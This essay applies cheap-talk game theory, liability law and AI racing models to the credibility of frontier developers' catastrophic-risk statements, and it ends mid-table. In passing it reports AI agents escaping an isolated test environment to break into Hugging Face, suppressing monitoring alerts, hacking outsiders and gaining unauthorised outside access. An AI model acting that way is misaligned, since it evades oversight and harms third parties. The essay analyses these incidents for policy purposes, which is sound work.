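# Where the interests of frontier AI developers in avoiding catastrophe part from the public's

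## What sender bias means and how it limits a safety statement

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Their leaders have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and say they want to avoid one. There is little reason to doubt that they do, since human extinction would kill an AI company's staff along with everyone else. But a developer can sincerely want to avoid catastrophe and still accept more risk or move faster than the public would want. The larger that difference, the less anyone can learn from what the developer says about safety.

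In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own AI models. One of the threats it covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with unintended goals, working inside an organisation that relies on it, might use its position to do serious harm. Anthropic rated this risk "low", having previously rated it "very low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Hardly anyone outside the company could check either rating, because the test results and the records of internal use belonged to Anthropic.

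Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic held a veto over publication, which it did not use. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the AI models were not yet capable enough to do worse, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR later got much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers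 go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public can't see most of the support for METR's conclusion.

Developers also face little accountability if a safety statement turns out to be wrong. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 comparison of AI governance regimes, reports that developers generally write their own safety commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria. It finds no forum where they must justify a safety decision.

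### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty, it binds no one, and the listener cannot check it. Cheap talk can still be true, and it can be worth listening to when the speaker and listener want similar things.

Cheap talk is a fair first approximation for statements about catastrophic risk, and it isolates what the public could learn if a statement had nothing behind it except the speaker's own preferences. A risk report is not pure cheap talk, though, because a company that expects to publish another in six months has a reputation to protect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and repeated dealings among the other sources of credibility that economists have studied. The threat of lawsuits may also add credibility. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims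 (Anthropic and AP)*, describes a suit in which eight US state attorneys general allege that OpenAI misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. No court has yet tested the allegation, and a judge can more easily compare a claim about a consumer product with the product's record than decide whether "low" was the right word for the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

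### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard treatment of sender bias. In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Here the sender is a developer and the receiver is the public.

Let the true danger *d* lie somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely as far as the public knows. The developer observes *d* and sends a message. The public then chooses a level of restraint *r*, also between 0 and 1, which might stand for delays, required safeguards or limits on use. The public wants restraint equal to the danger, and its loss is the square of the miss, (*r* − *d*)². The developer wants restraint equal to *d* − *b*, and its loss is (*r* − *d* + *b*)². The number *b* is the sender bias: the gap between the action the speaker wants and the action the listener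 would want if both knew the same facts. (Textbooks usually have the sender wanting more of the action. Wanting less gives the same results in mirror image.)

Like the public, the developer in this model wants more restraint when the danger is greater, but it always wants slightly less than the public does. The public also knows *b*, the size of this difference. That assumption favors the public, since nobody knows *b* in reality.

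Even so, fully honest reporting can't last. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the public believes every number it hears. A developer that finds a danger of 0.60 would like restraint of 0.55, so it reports 0.55. The public catches on and adds 0.05 to whatever it hears. Now the developer does best to report 0.50, and the public again underestimates the danger. As long as *b* is above zero and the developer can shade its report slightly, the public has no lasting rule for working out the exact danger from the report.

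A biased developer may still report honestly if its bias is small relative to the gaps between possible levels of danger. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course in game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example with four possible states, spaced a quarter apart, and a bias of 3/16. Suppose we reverse the direction of the bias, so that the public sets restraint equal to the reported danger and the developer wants 3/16 less than the true danger calls for. A developer that finds a danger of 3/4 then misses its preferred restraint by 3/16 if it is honest and by 1/16 if it reports 1/2, so it understates the danger. With a bias below 1/8, the same developer would tell the truth, because reporting 1/2 would leave restraint further from its preferred level than honesty would.

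Coarse messages can be credible because a developer that can name only a broad range for the danger cannot exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would overshoot its aim. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a way of speaking and a way of responding that neither side gains by abandoning), the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in part of the proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* and confirmed that the theorem is correct.

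The boundaries follow from one condition. At a boundary *t*, the developer must be indifferent between the message for the interval above and the message for the interval below. The public answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. If the upper interval has length ℓ and the lower one length ℓ′, those midpoints are *t* + ℓ/2 and *t* − ℓ′/2, and the developer's preferred restraint, *t* − *b*, has to lie halfway between them. That gives

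ℓ′ = ℓ + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one above it. With *N* intervals, the lengths add up to *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, where ℓ is now the length of the topmost, and this total must equal 1. The topmost interval has a positive length only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The largest *N* that passes this test is the largest number of distinct messages the developer can make credible. The last column below compares the public's average squared error with its error when it hears nothing.

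| Sender bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Lowest-danger message covers | Highest-danger message covers | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.263 | 0.977 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.867 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

Once the developer's bias, *b*, reaches a quarter of the scale, its safety statements convey no information, even though the restraint it wants still rises point for point with the danger. When the bias is small, little information is lost. Whether safety statements are worth reading therefore depends on the size of *b*, and knowing only that developers have their own interests is little help in deciding.

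### Why alarming reports carry more detail

When *b* = 0.05, a developer can credibly convey that the danger is below 0.533, between 0.533 and 0.867, or above 0.867, and the public responds with restraint of about 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93, respectively. The most reassuring message covers more than half the scale, and the most alarming covers about an eighth.

A developer that wants less restraint is always tempted to send a reassuring message, so the public has to read such a message as covering a wide range of cases, some of them fairly bad. The public has little reason to suspect the developer of overstating the danger, because alarming reports run against its interest. Those reports can therefore be precise and still be believed.

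Some of what Anthropic published in August fits the pattern. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several specific admissions, including an instance of agents working unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Readers can take an embarrassing detail like that more or less at face value. The overall ratings are much vaguer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, very low but higher than for earlier models in April, and "low" in August.

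A second METR review, of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research, shows how much a word like "low" can leave out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Both can be true, but a reader told only that the risk was "low" would not have known there was any question about the threshold.

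Vague ratings do not prove bias, however, because an unbiased developer (*b* = 0) would use the same words if it did not know the risk to within a factor of ten.

### How far to trust the numbers

The intervals in the table are the best case. Every game of this kind also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the public ignores all messages and the developer therefore has no reason to make them informative, even though both are behaving rationally. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium instead, and Wolitzky reports some later support for that choice. The argument is that a speaker whose bias is well known should always be able to admit credibly to the state that suits it least, which for a developer is maximum danger. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals meets this condition.

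Senders in experiments tend to be more candid than the theory allows. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, cite laboratory studies in which human senders often revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. They then tested eight language models as senders, giving each the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and had it write one message. On a scale from 0 for silence to 1 for full disclosure, a strategic sender would score 0.53 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.18 at a bias of 0.12. The language models averaged 0.96 and 0.82, excluding one that broke the required format too often to count. The models mostly announced the true value plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. A safety report that lawyers, investors and rivals will read is presumably more calculated than a one-line answer in an experiment,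 so the result is only a weak reason for optimism about companies. It does suggest that the table shows a limit for strategic speakers rather than a forecast for all speakers.

The model's results are also pessimistic partly because it has only one dimension. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale. The seller cannot credibly praise both, but can credibly tell the buyer which is better, because the seller benefits equally from selling either. Similarly, a developer might be believable when it says that its AI model is more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity, even if the public discounts its claims about the level of danger in each. This works only if the developer does not mind which of the two the public restrains, and Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust to small changes in the sender's preferences.

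A second informed sender can also help. When two senders have seen the same facts, the receiver can sometimes get the whole truth by responding to any disagreement between them with an action that both dislike. An outside evaluator with deep access is a better candidate for the second sender than a rival developer, because rivals don't see each other's private test results.

With squared losses, the developer's average loss equals the public's average loss plus *b*², so both sides are better off when the messages are more informative. Before it knows what its tests will show, a biased developer would therefore like to be believed, but its bias prevents this. This gives it a motive to look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that leave it worse off if they turn out false or it abandons them.

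### Lying, honest disagreement and ill will

Sender bias is different from lying. In the three-interval case, the developer never says anything false. When it reports a danger below 0.533, the danger is below 0.533, and the public loses information only because the report is vague. A speaker with no bias can also make false statements. Anthropic had to revise one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after it discovered that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The earlier rating was wrong, but the company seems to have believed it.

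A mistake and shading the truth can look identical from the outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its AI model Claude had hacked outsiders, attributed them to misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Either a mistake or shading would produce that sequence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies how a speaker's messages also depend on the consequences it faces for lying, such as guilt or legal penalties. Harsher consequences change the messages but not *b*, because *b* measures what the developer wants the public to do.

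Sender bias in the strict sense is a preference difference, meaning that the developer and the public would want different things even if they held the same beliefs. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and the public puts it at 3%, they may want different things for that reason alone, but this is a belief difference and not sender bias.

Differences in belief and differences in preference affect a developer's willingness to publish evidence in different ways. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to move the other, on average, towards his or her own starting point. A developer that honestly thinks the public is too fearful should therefore expect openness to calm it, and so has a reason to publish. A developer that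 shares the public's beliefs but wants less restraint has no such reason once it holds bad results. Reluctance to show evidence is therefore a sign of a difference in preference, but a weak one, because even an unbiased developer has trade secrets to protect. People who would profit from a low estimate of the danger may also come to hold one sincerely, and then they cannot tell by introspection whether they differ from the public in belief or in preference.

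People arguing about AI companies also often confuse sender bias with ill will. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed things the company had done that fit poorly with its professed caution, including making deals for $500 billion of computing power and dropping unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with acts that had cost the company money, such as its support for the California AI safety law SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz, who relates the exchange and is often harsh about Anthropic, sees no nefarious schemes in Amodei's list. Much of this dispute is about character, which *b* does not measure. A cynic would have a *b* of zero if his gains and losses happened to match the public's, while people of entire good will can have a large *b* if they stand to gain more than the public from going ahead,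 or care less about some of the harm.

### A threshold for going ahead

Restraint in the Crawford–Sobel model is a matter of degree. Many of the most important decisions are closer to yes or no, such as whether to train the next AI model now and whether to release it. A simpler formula is more useful for these decisions.

Let *B* be the benefit of going ahead if all goes well, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the chance of one. Set the value of holding back at zero. Going ahead is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below

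*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The acceptance threshold is the highest chance of catastrophe at which an actor still prefers to go ahead. If *B* = 1 and *L* = 100, values chosen for illustration rather than measured, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. An actor who cares half as much about everything, benefits and losses alike, has the same threshold. The fact that developers would suffer in a catastrophe too therefore proves little unless their loss is compared with their gain. If *B* is 2 for the developer while *L* stays at 100, perhaps because it gains privately from being first, its threshold rises to about 2%. Suppose developer and public then agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1.5%. The developer wants to go ahead and the public wants it to stop. They disagree only when the estimate is between 1% and 2%, so further evidence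 about the danger will reconcile them only if it moves the estimate out of that range. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance between the two thresholds has the same role as *b* on the scale of restraint, though the numbers are not interchangeable. Whether the developer's word can be believed then depends on a separate test, described under "Estimating the size and direction of the bias".

Differing beliefs affect the actors' estimates of the danger, *p*, but not their thresholds, *p*\*. Two actors with the same 1% threshold will disagree just as strongly if one estimates the danger at 0.5% and the other at 3%, but better evidence could resolve their disagreement.

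Anthropic's August report also covers benefits, in a section on what the world gains from the company operating at the frontier. It is an open question whether the public would assign the same value to *B* as the developer does, and whether both face the same *L*. Later sections change one term at a time, starting with *L*. The value of zero for holding back can also be disputed, since a developer that expects a more careless rival to go ahead in its place will not consider holding back safe.

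## The losses developers share with the public and the losses they do not

Defenders of AI companies often point out that the people who run them would die in an extinction too. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If AI wipes out humanity, AI executives and their families die with everyone else.
2. They value those lives about as much as other people value theirs.
3. So they will refuse any risk of extinction that the public would want them to refuse.

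The claims about death and family are hard to dispute. How much a person would lose in an extinction depends on things like age and children, and hardly at all on whether they run an AI company. An executive and an ordinary citizen therefore have about the same loss, *L*, in the formula for the acceptance threshold, *p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *L*). Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, an AI executive would suffer the harm along with everyone else.

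But the threshold also depends on *B*, and people with the same threshold can still disagree about how likely disaster is. So if developers and the public disagree about whether to take a risk of extinction, they must differ in what they gain or in what they believe, including about what rivals would do.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it will endanger humanity, and calling off the project would badly damage her career. She values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times more than her career. At a 1% risk, she goes ahead if humanity's future is worth less to her than 99 times what she would lose by stopping, so the prospect of losing about a tenth of her career is enough. She can go ahead even though she cares about extinction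 and would expect to die if it happened.

Some AI executives go ahead even though they take the danger seriously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument, that nobody would build something they thought might well kill them. But the estimate does not show how much risk Amodei would accept in a decision at Anthropic, because it covers AI built by anyone, not the risk that one decision adds.

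The fear of death is an even weaker restraint on an individual employee. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction from AI, describes an engineer who thinks that everyone will probably die but that his own work barely changes the odds, and who enjoys the money and status in the meantime. The section "The argument that someone worse would build it" covers how far a whole company can reason this way.

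### Why the number of victims cancels out

Critics of AI companies argue that an executive who risks extinction will take far too much risk, because only one of the eight billion lives at stake is his own. AI Impacts, for example, argues that most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so anyone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is good for society. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous expert wrote that developers could gain trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy, and that nobody could hold them liable for the deaths if it caused an extinction.

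The number of victims can't produce this result by itself. Suppose that each of *n* people gains *B* if all goes well and loses *L* in a catastrophe. Added up over everyone, the threshold is

*nB* / (*nB* + *nL*) = *B* / (*B* + *L*),

and *n* has dropped out. If eight billion identical and entirely selfish people voted on how much risk to accept, they would choose the same threshold as one selfish executive who was just like them. Caring about others makes no difference either, provided the executive counts what they would gain as well as what they would lose.

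AI Impacts' argument depends on the private gain. If an executive gains ten times as much as other people and loses the same, his threshold for accepting the risk is about 9% when theirs is about 1%. The next section discusses where such gains might come from. The calculation also leaves out people who are not yet born, who are discussed in "How delay and future people are weighed".

### Catastrophes that the developer survives

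Many of the catastrophes that worry governments would leave most people alive, including most AI executives. An AI model might help someone shut down a power grid or release a pathogen that kills a million people. Executives would share some of the danger from a pandemic, since a pathogen that killed one person in a thousand at random would be as likely to kill them as anyone else. But an attack on hospitals on another continent might not harm them at all. Harm that falls on others and that the developer does not pay for is an external loss.

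The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats this as a market failure. It warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The report's example is intimate imagery made without the subject's consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Catastrophes can also be hard to trace, since investigators might never learn which AI model, if any, had helped to design a pathogen.

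In the earlier example, *B* is 1, *L* is 100 and the public's threshold is about 1%. If the developer bears only a tenth of the loss, its own *L* is 10 and its threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. When the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 9%, the developer will want to go ahead and the public will want it to stop, even if they agree on all the facts.

This calculation overstates the developer's gain by assuming that it keeps the whole benefit. If AI helps to find a cure for a disease, the patients probably gain more than the AI company. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss and keeps a tenth of the benefit has the same 1% threshold as the public. If it keeps only a twentieth of the benefit, its threshold falls to about 0.5%, and it is more cautious than the public. So external losses make a developer too bold only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss.

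### The judgment-proof problem

The law can turn an external loss into a developer's own loss by making the developer pay for the harm it causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on safety. Limited liability protects the utility's shareholders in the same way, since they can lose only what they invested.

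The table below applies this to the threshold, with the benefit kept at 1 for both sides and the developer's loss assumed to be at most 10.

| Harm in a catastrophe | Public's threshold | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

As the possible harm grows, the public becomes more cautious but the developer does not. If the catastrophe is large enough, the developer therefore accepts more risk than the public, however much of the benefit it gives away. For example, a developer that keeps only a twentieth of the benefit has a threshold of about 0.5% in all three rows. It is more cautious than the public when the harm is 100, but accepts five times as much risk as the public when the harm is 1,000.

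Shavell found that the problem is less severe if the law makes companies pay only when they have been negligent. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, and taking care only makes harm less likely. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing at all, so even one that could not pay the full damages may find the care worthwhile. (If its assets are small enough, it will be negligent anyway.)

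In a case about AI, a court would have difficulty deciding what proper care is. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to assign liability. The developer, the company that built an application on its model, and the user may also share responsibility.

### What insurance can cover

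Insurance can get round the limit on what a company can pay. An insurer with enough money covers the whole loss and charges a premium that reflects the danger, so the developer pays for the risk before anything goes wrong. By Shavell's argument, however, companies may not want such a policy. If the man with $30,000 insures himself against a liability of $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. For the same reason, a company that cares only about its average profit would not buy the policy.

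Insurance may also be unavailable for the largest harms. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in it that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit, but those parties can recover only as much as the company can pay.

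Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes that warning, along with the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round some of them. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible danger in a prospectus, and "Estimating the size and direction of the bias" discusses how much weight such warnings deserve.

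Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus presents all these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He would like the company to publish a second document about the harms to everyone else, such as a person whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flags. A prospectus is supposed to inform investors, so the omission is not evidence of indifference. But it illustrates external loss well, because harm to strangers belongs in a list of risks to shareholders only to the extent that it might cost the shareholders something.

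Anthropic has a wider duty than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public good. If its directors act on that duty, they will count some harms that the company would never have to pay for. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort and not results, so outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the duty makes.

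### Making developers pay before a catastrophe

A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, it makes customers less careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. An insurer of frontier AI would struggle to observe care. METR's reviewers read an internal version of Anthropic's risk report and still thought it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. An insurer could at least refuse to sell a policy until the developer showed it more evidence.

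In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that AI developers should have to insure themselves against events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a limit. Nuclear power is the usual precedent for this arrangement. The limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the public to bear any harm above it.

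Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who are not the company's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't punish the company by leaving. He recommends a narrow requirement that would push the main developers into a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research, and he acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record. Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win business or encouraged customers to complete checklists rather than reduce risk.

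Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed using the courts instead. When an AI system causes a modest harm of a kind that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. Suppose a decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance of causing a related accident that does little damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the small accident. That award might be more than the company could pay, so the method works best when small accidents are far more common than catastrophes.

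*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several other objections to Weil's plan. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process may not allow it. Small accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find. Developers would also get only a vague signal about what to do differently. The paper proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and collect risk-based fees in advance. This proposal does not solve the problem of extinction, because a government could not pay compensation for that either.

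Human extinction would kill a developer's executives too. Liability and the fear of death therefore give developers the least incentive to prevent catastrophes of intermediate size, which would cost far more than a developer could pay but leave its leaders alive.

### Would a serious accident ruin the company?

A defender of the developers can reply that legal liability is only part of what a developer could face after a serious accident. Customers might leave, regulators might shut down its models, and its best researchers might quit. Anthropic's prospectus warns of liability, regulatory costs and lost trust after a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A company that expects large profits could lose those too, so the most it can lose is much higher than its balance sheet suggests. For a successful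 frontier developer, that amount may be enormous.

The threat of bankruptcy is a good reason to expect developers to work hard at preventing accidents up to about the size that would destroy them. Beyond that size, it gives them no further reason for care, because bankruptcy is no worse for the shareholders if the accident kills ten million people than if it kills ten thousand.

Some of the damage would also fall on competitors. Trout considers the effects of an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that hurt the whole nuclear industry's reputation. If one developer's accident drives customers away from all of them, that developer bears only part of the loss. Trout also asks whether the AI industry might be too big to fail, in which case a government might rescue a company that had caused a disaster. Delaying a model is also certain to cost a developer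 money now, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

The best current test of the defender's reply is a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls this a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and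 give up any profits from the risky ones.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

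The suit gives the defender's reply some support. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but the state is seeking to penalise OpenAI for the danger to the public as well as the damage done. If Bonta wins, other developers will have reason to fear the courts well before a catastrophe happens, which is much of what Weil wanted from punitive damages.

Bonta's demand for profits is also a good answer to the judgment-proof problem, because a company that cannot pay for a huge harm can usually hand back what it gained. Handing back gains reduces *B* in the threshold formula instead of raising *L*. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss but expects to keep only a tenth of the gain has a threshold of 1% again. But a frontier developer's gains may not take the form of profits. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, so a court that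 ordered it to give up its profits from that period might have found nothing to take.

No court has ruled on the case yet, and incidents of this size have not ruined anyone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public even as its prospectus disclosed that four of its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Both sides of the argument would predict small penalties for small accidents, so these cases are little evidence of how a company would fare after a large one.

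Lawsuits may also make developers less candid. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Chakravorti highlights a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The threat of a lawsuit can bring a developer's threshold closer to the public's, but it also discourages the developer from publishing the alarming reports that the public can most readily believe.

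## What a developer gains by being first

A developer that shares every loss with the public will still accept more risk than the public wants if it has more to gain. The private prize, *V*, is what a developer gains by being first, beyond the benefit everyone gets. Money is the most obvious part, but the prize can also include a market position that rivals find hard to attack, influence over how people use AI, and scientific fame, which goes almost entirely to whoever is first.

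The public has little stake in most of what a developer gains by being first. If one company's AI finds a cure a month before a rival's would have, patients get the cure a month sooner, and that gain is part of the common benefit, *B*. The companies also care a great deal about whose shareholders get rich and whose scientists get the credit, but this hardly matters to patients.

With the prize included, the developer's acceptance threshold becomes

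(*B* + *V*) / (*B* + *V* + *L*).

In the earlier example, *B* is 1, *L* is 100 and the public's threshold is about 1%. A prize of 10 raises the developer's threshold to 11/111, or about 10%.

A *V* of 10 is an illustration, and perhaps a generous one. It means that for the prize alone, the developer would accept a 9% chance of a catastrophe that might kill its own leaders. Most people would refuse those odds for money, especially if they were already rich, but someone who thinks the winner will shape the future of humanity might accept them.

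### Trading safety for speed

The formula treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but developers partly choose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

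A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which the second team values at (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that

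*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader can take only that many precautions without risking its lead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it builds an AI that has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The chance falls to 50% if enmity is 0.2, and if enmity is 0.1 or below, the leader takes every precaution.

Enmity, *e*, is the private prize as a share of the difference in value between winning and a catastrophe. In the earlier example, winning is worth 11 and a catastrophe −100, a difference of 111. The prize makes up 10 of that, so *e* is about 0.09. At that level, a leader that was comfortably ahead would take every precaution, but leads are sometimes small. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives an average chance of disaster of about 9% with two teams and 20% with five, both above the public's threshold of 1%.

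The same numbers would give complete safety if no team knew how capable any team was, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the race makes it more dangerous. Knowing that a rival is just behind gives a team a reason to cut corners.

The percentages depend on how much faster a team can go by skimping on safety. They apply when dropping every precaution speeds up a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If skimping adds less speed than that, the race is safer. Nobody has measured how much speed it adds for a frontier developer.

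### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race that does not slow down even as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the argument also applies to companies.

Two players can each deploy a very powerful AI, and the first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and it produces a value *W*. (Tan calls this value *V*, which is a different quantity from the private prize.) The follower gets a share *S* of that value and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the AI brings ruin, which costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

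- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*W* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*W* − (1 − π)*D*

The ruin term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, because the follower suffers in the leader's catastrophe as much as the leader does. Each player deploys once leading is worth more than following. When the two payoffs are set equal, the ruin terms cancel, and the players deploy as soon as *W* reaches

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

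Whether deploying is worth it at all is another matter. The leader's own payoff is positive only when *W* is above

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

In the table, the cost is 1, the chance of alignment is 90% and the follower gets nothing. The last column shows Tan's benchmark for society, the value at which the two players' combined payoff becomes positive.

| Cost of ruin to each player | Players deploy at | Leader breaks even at | Both together break even at |
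|---|---|---|---|
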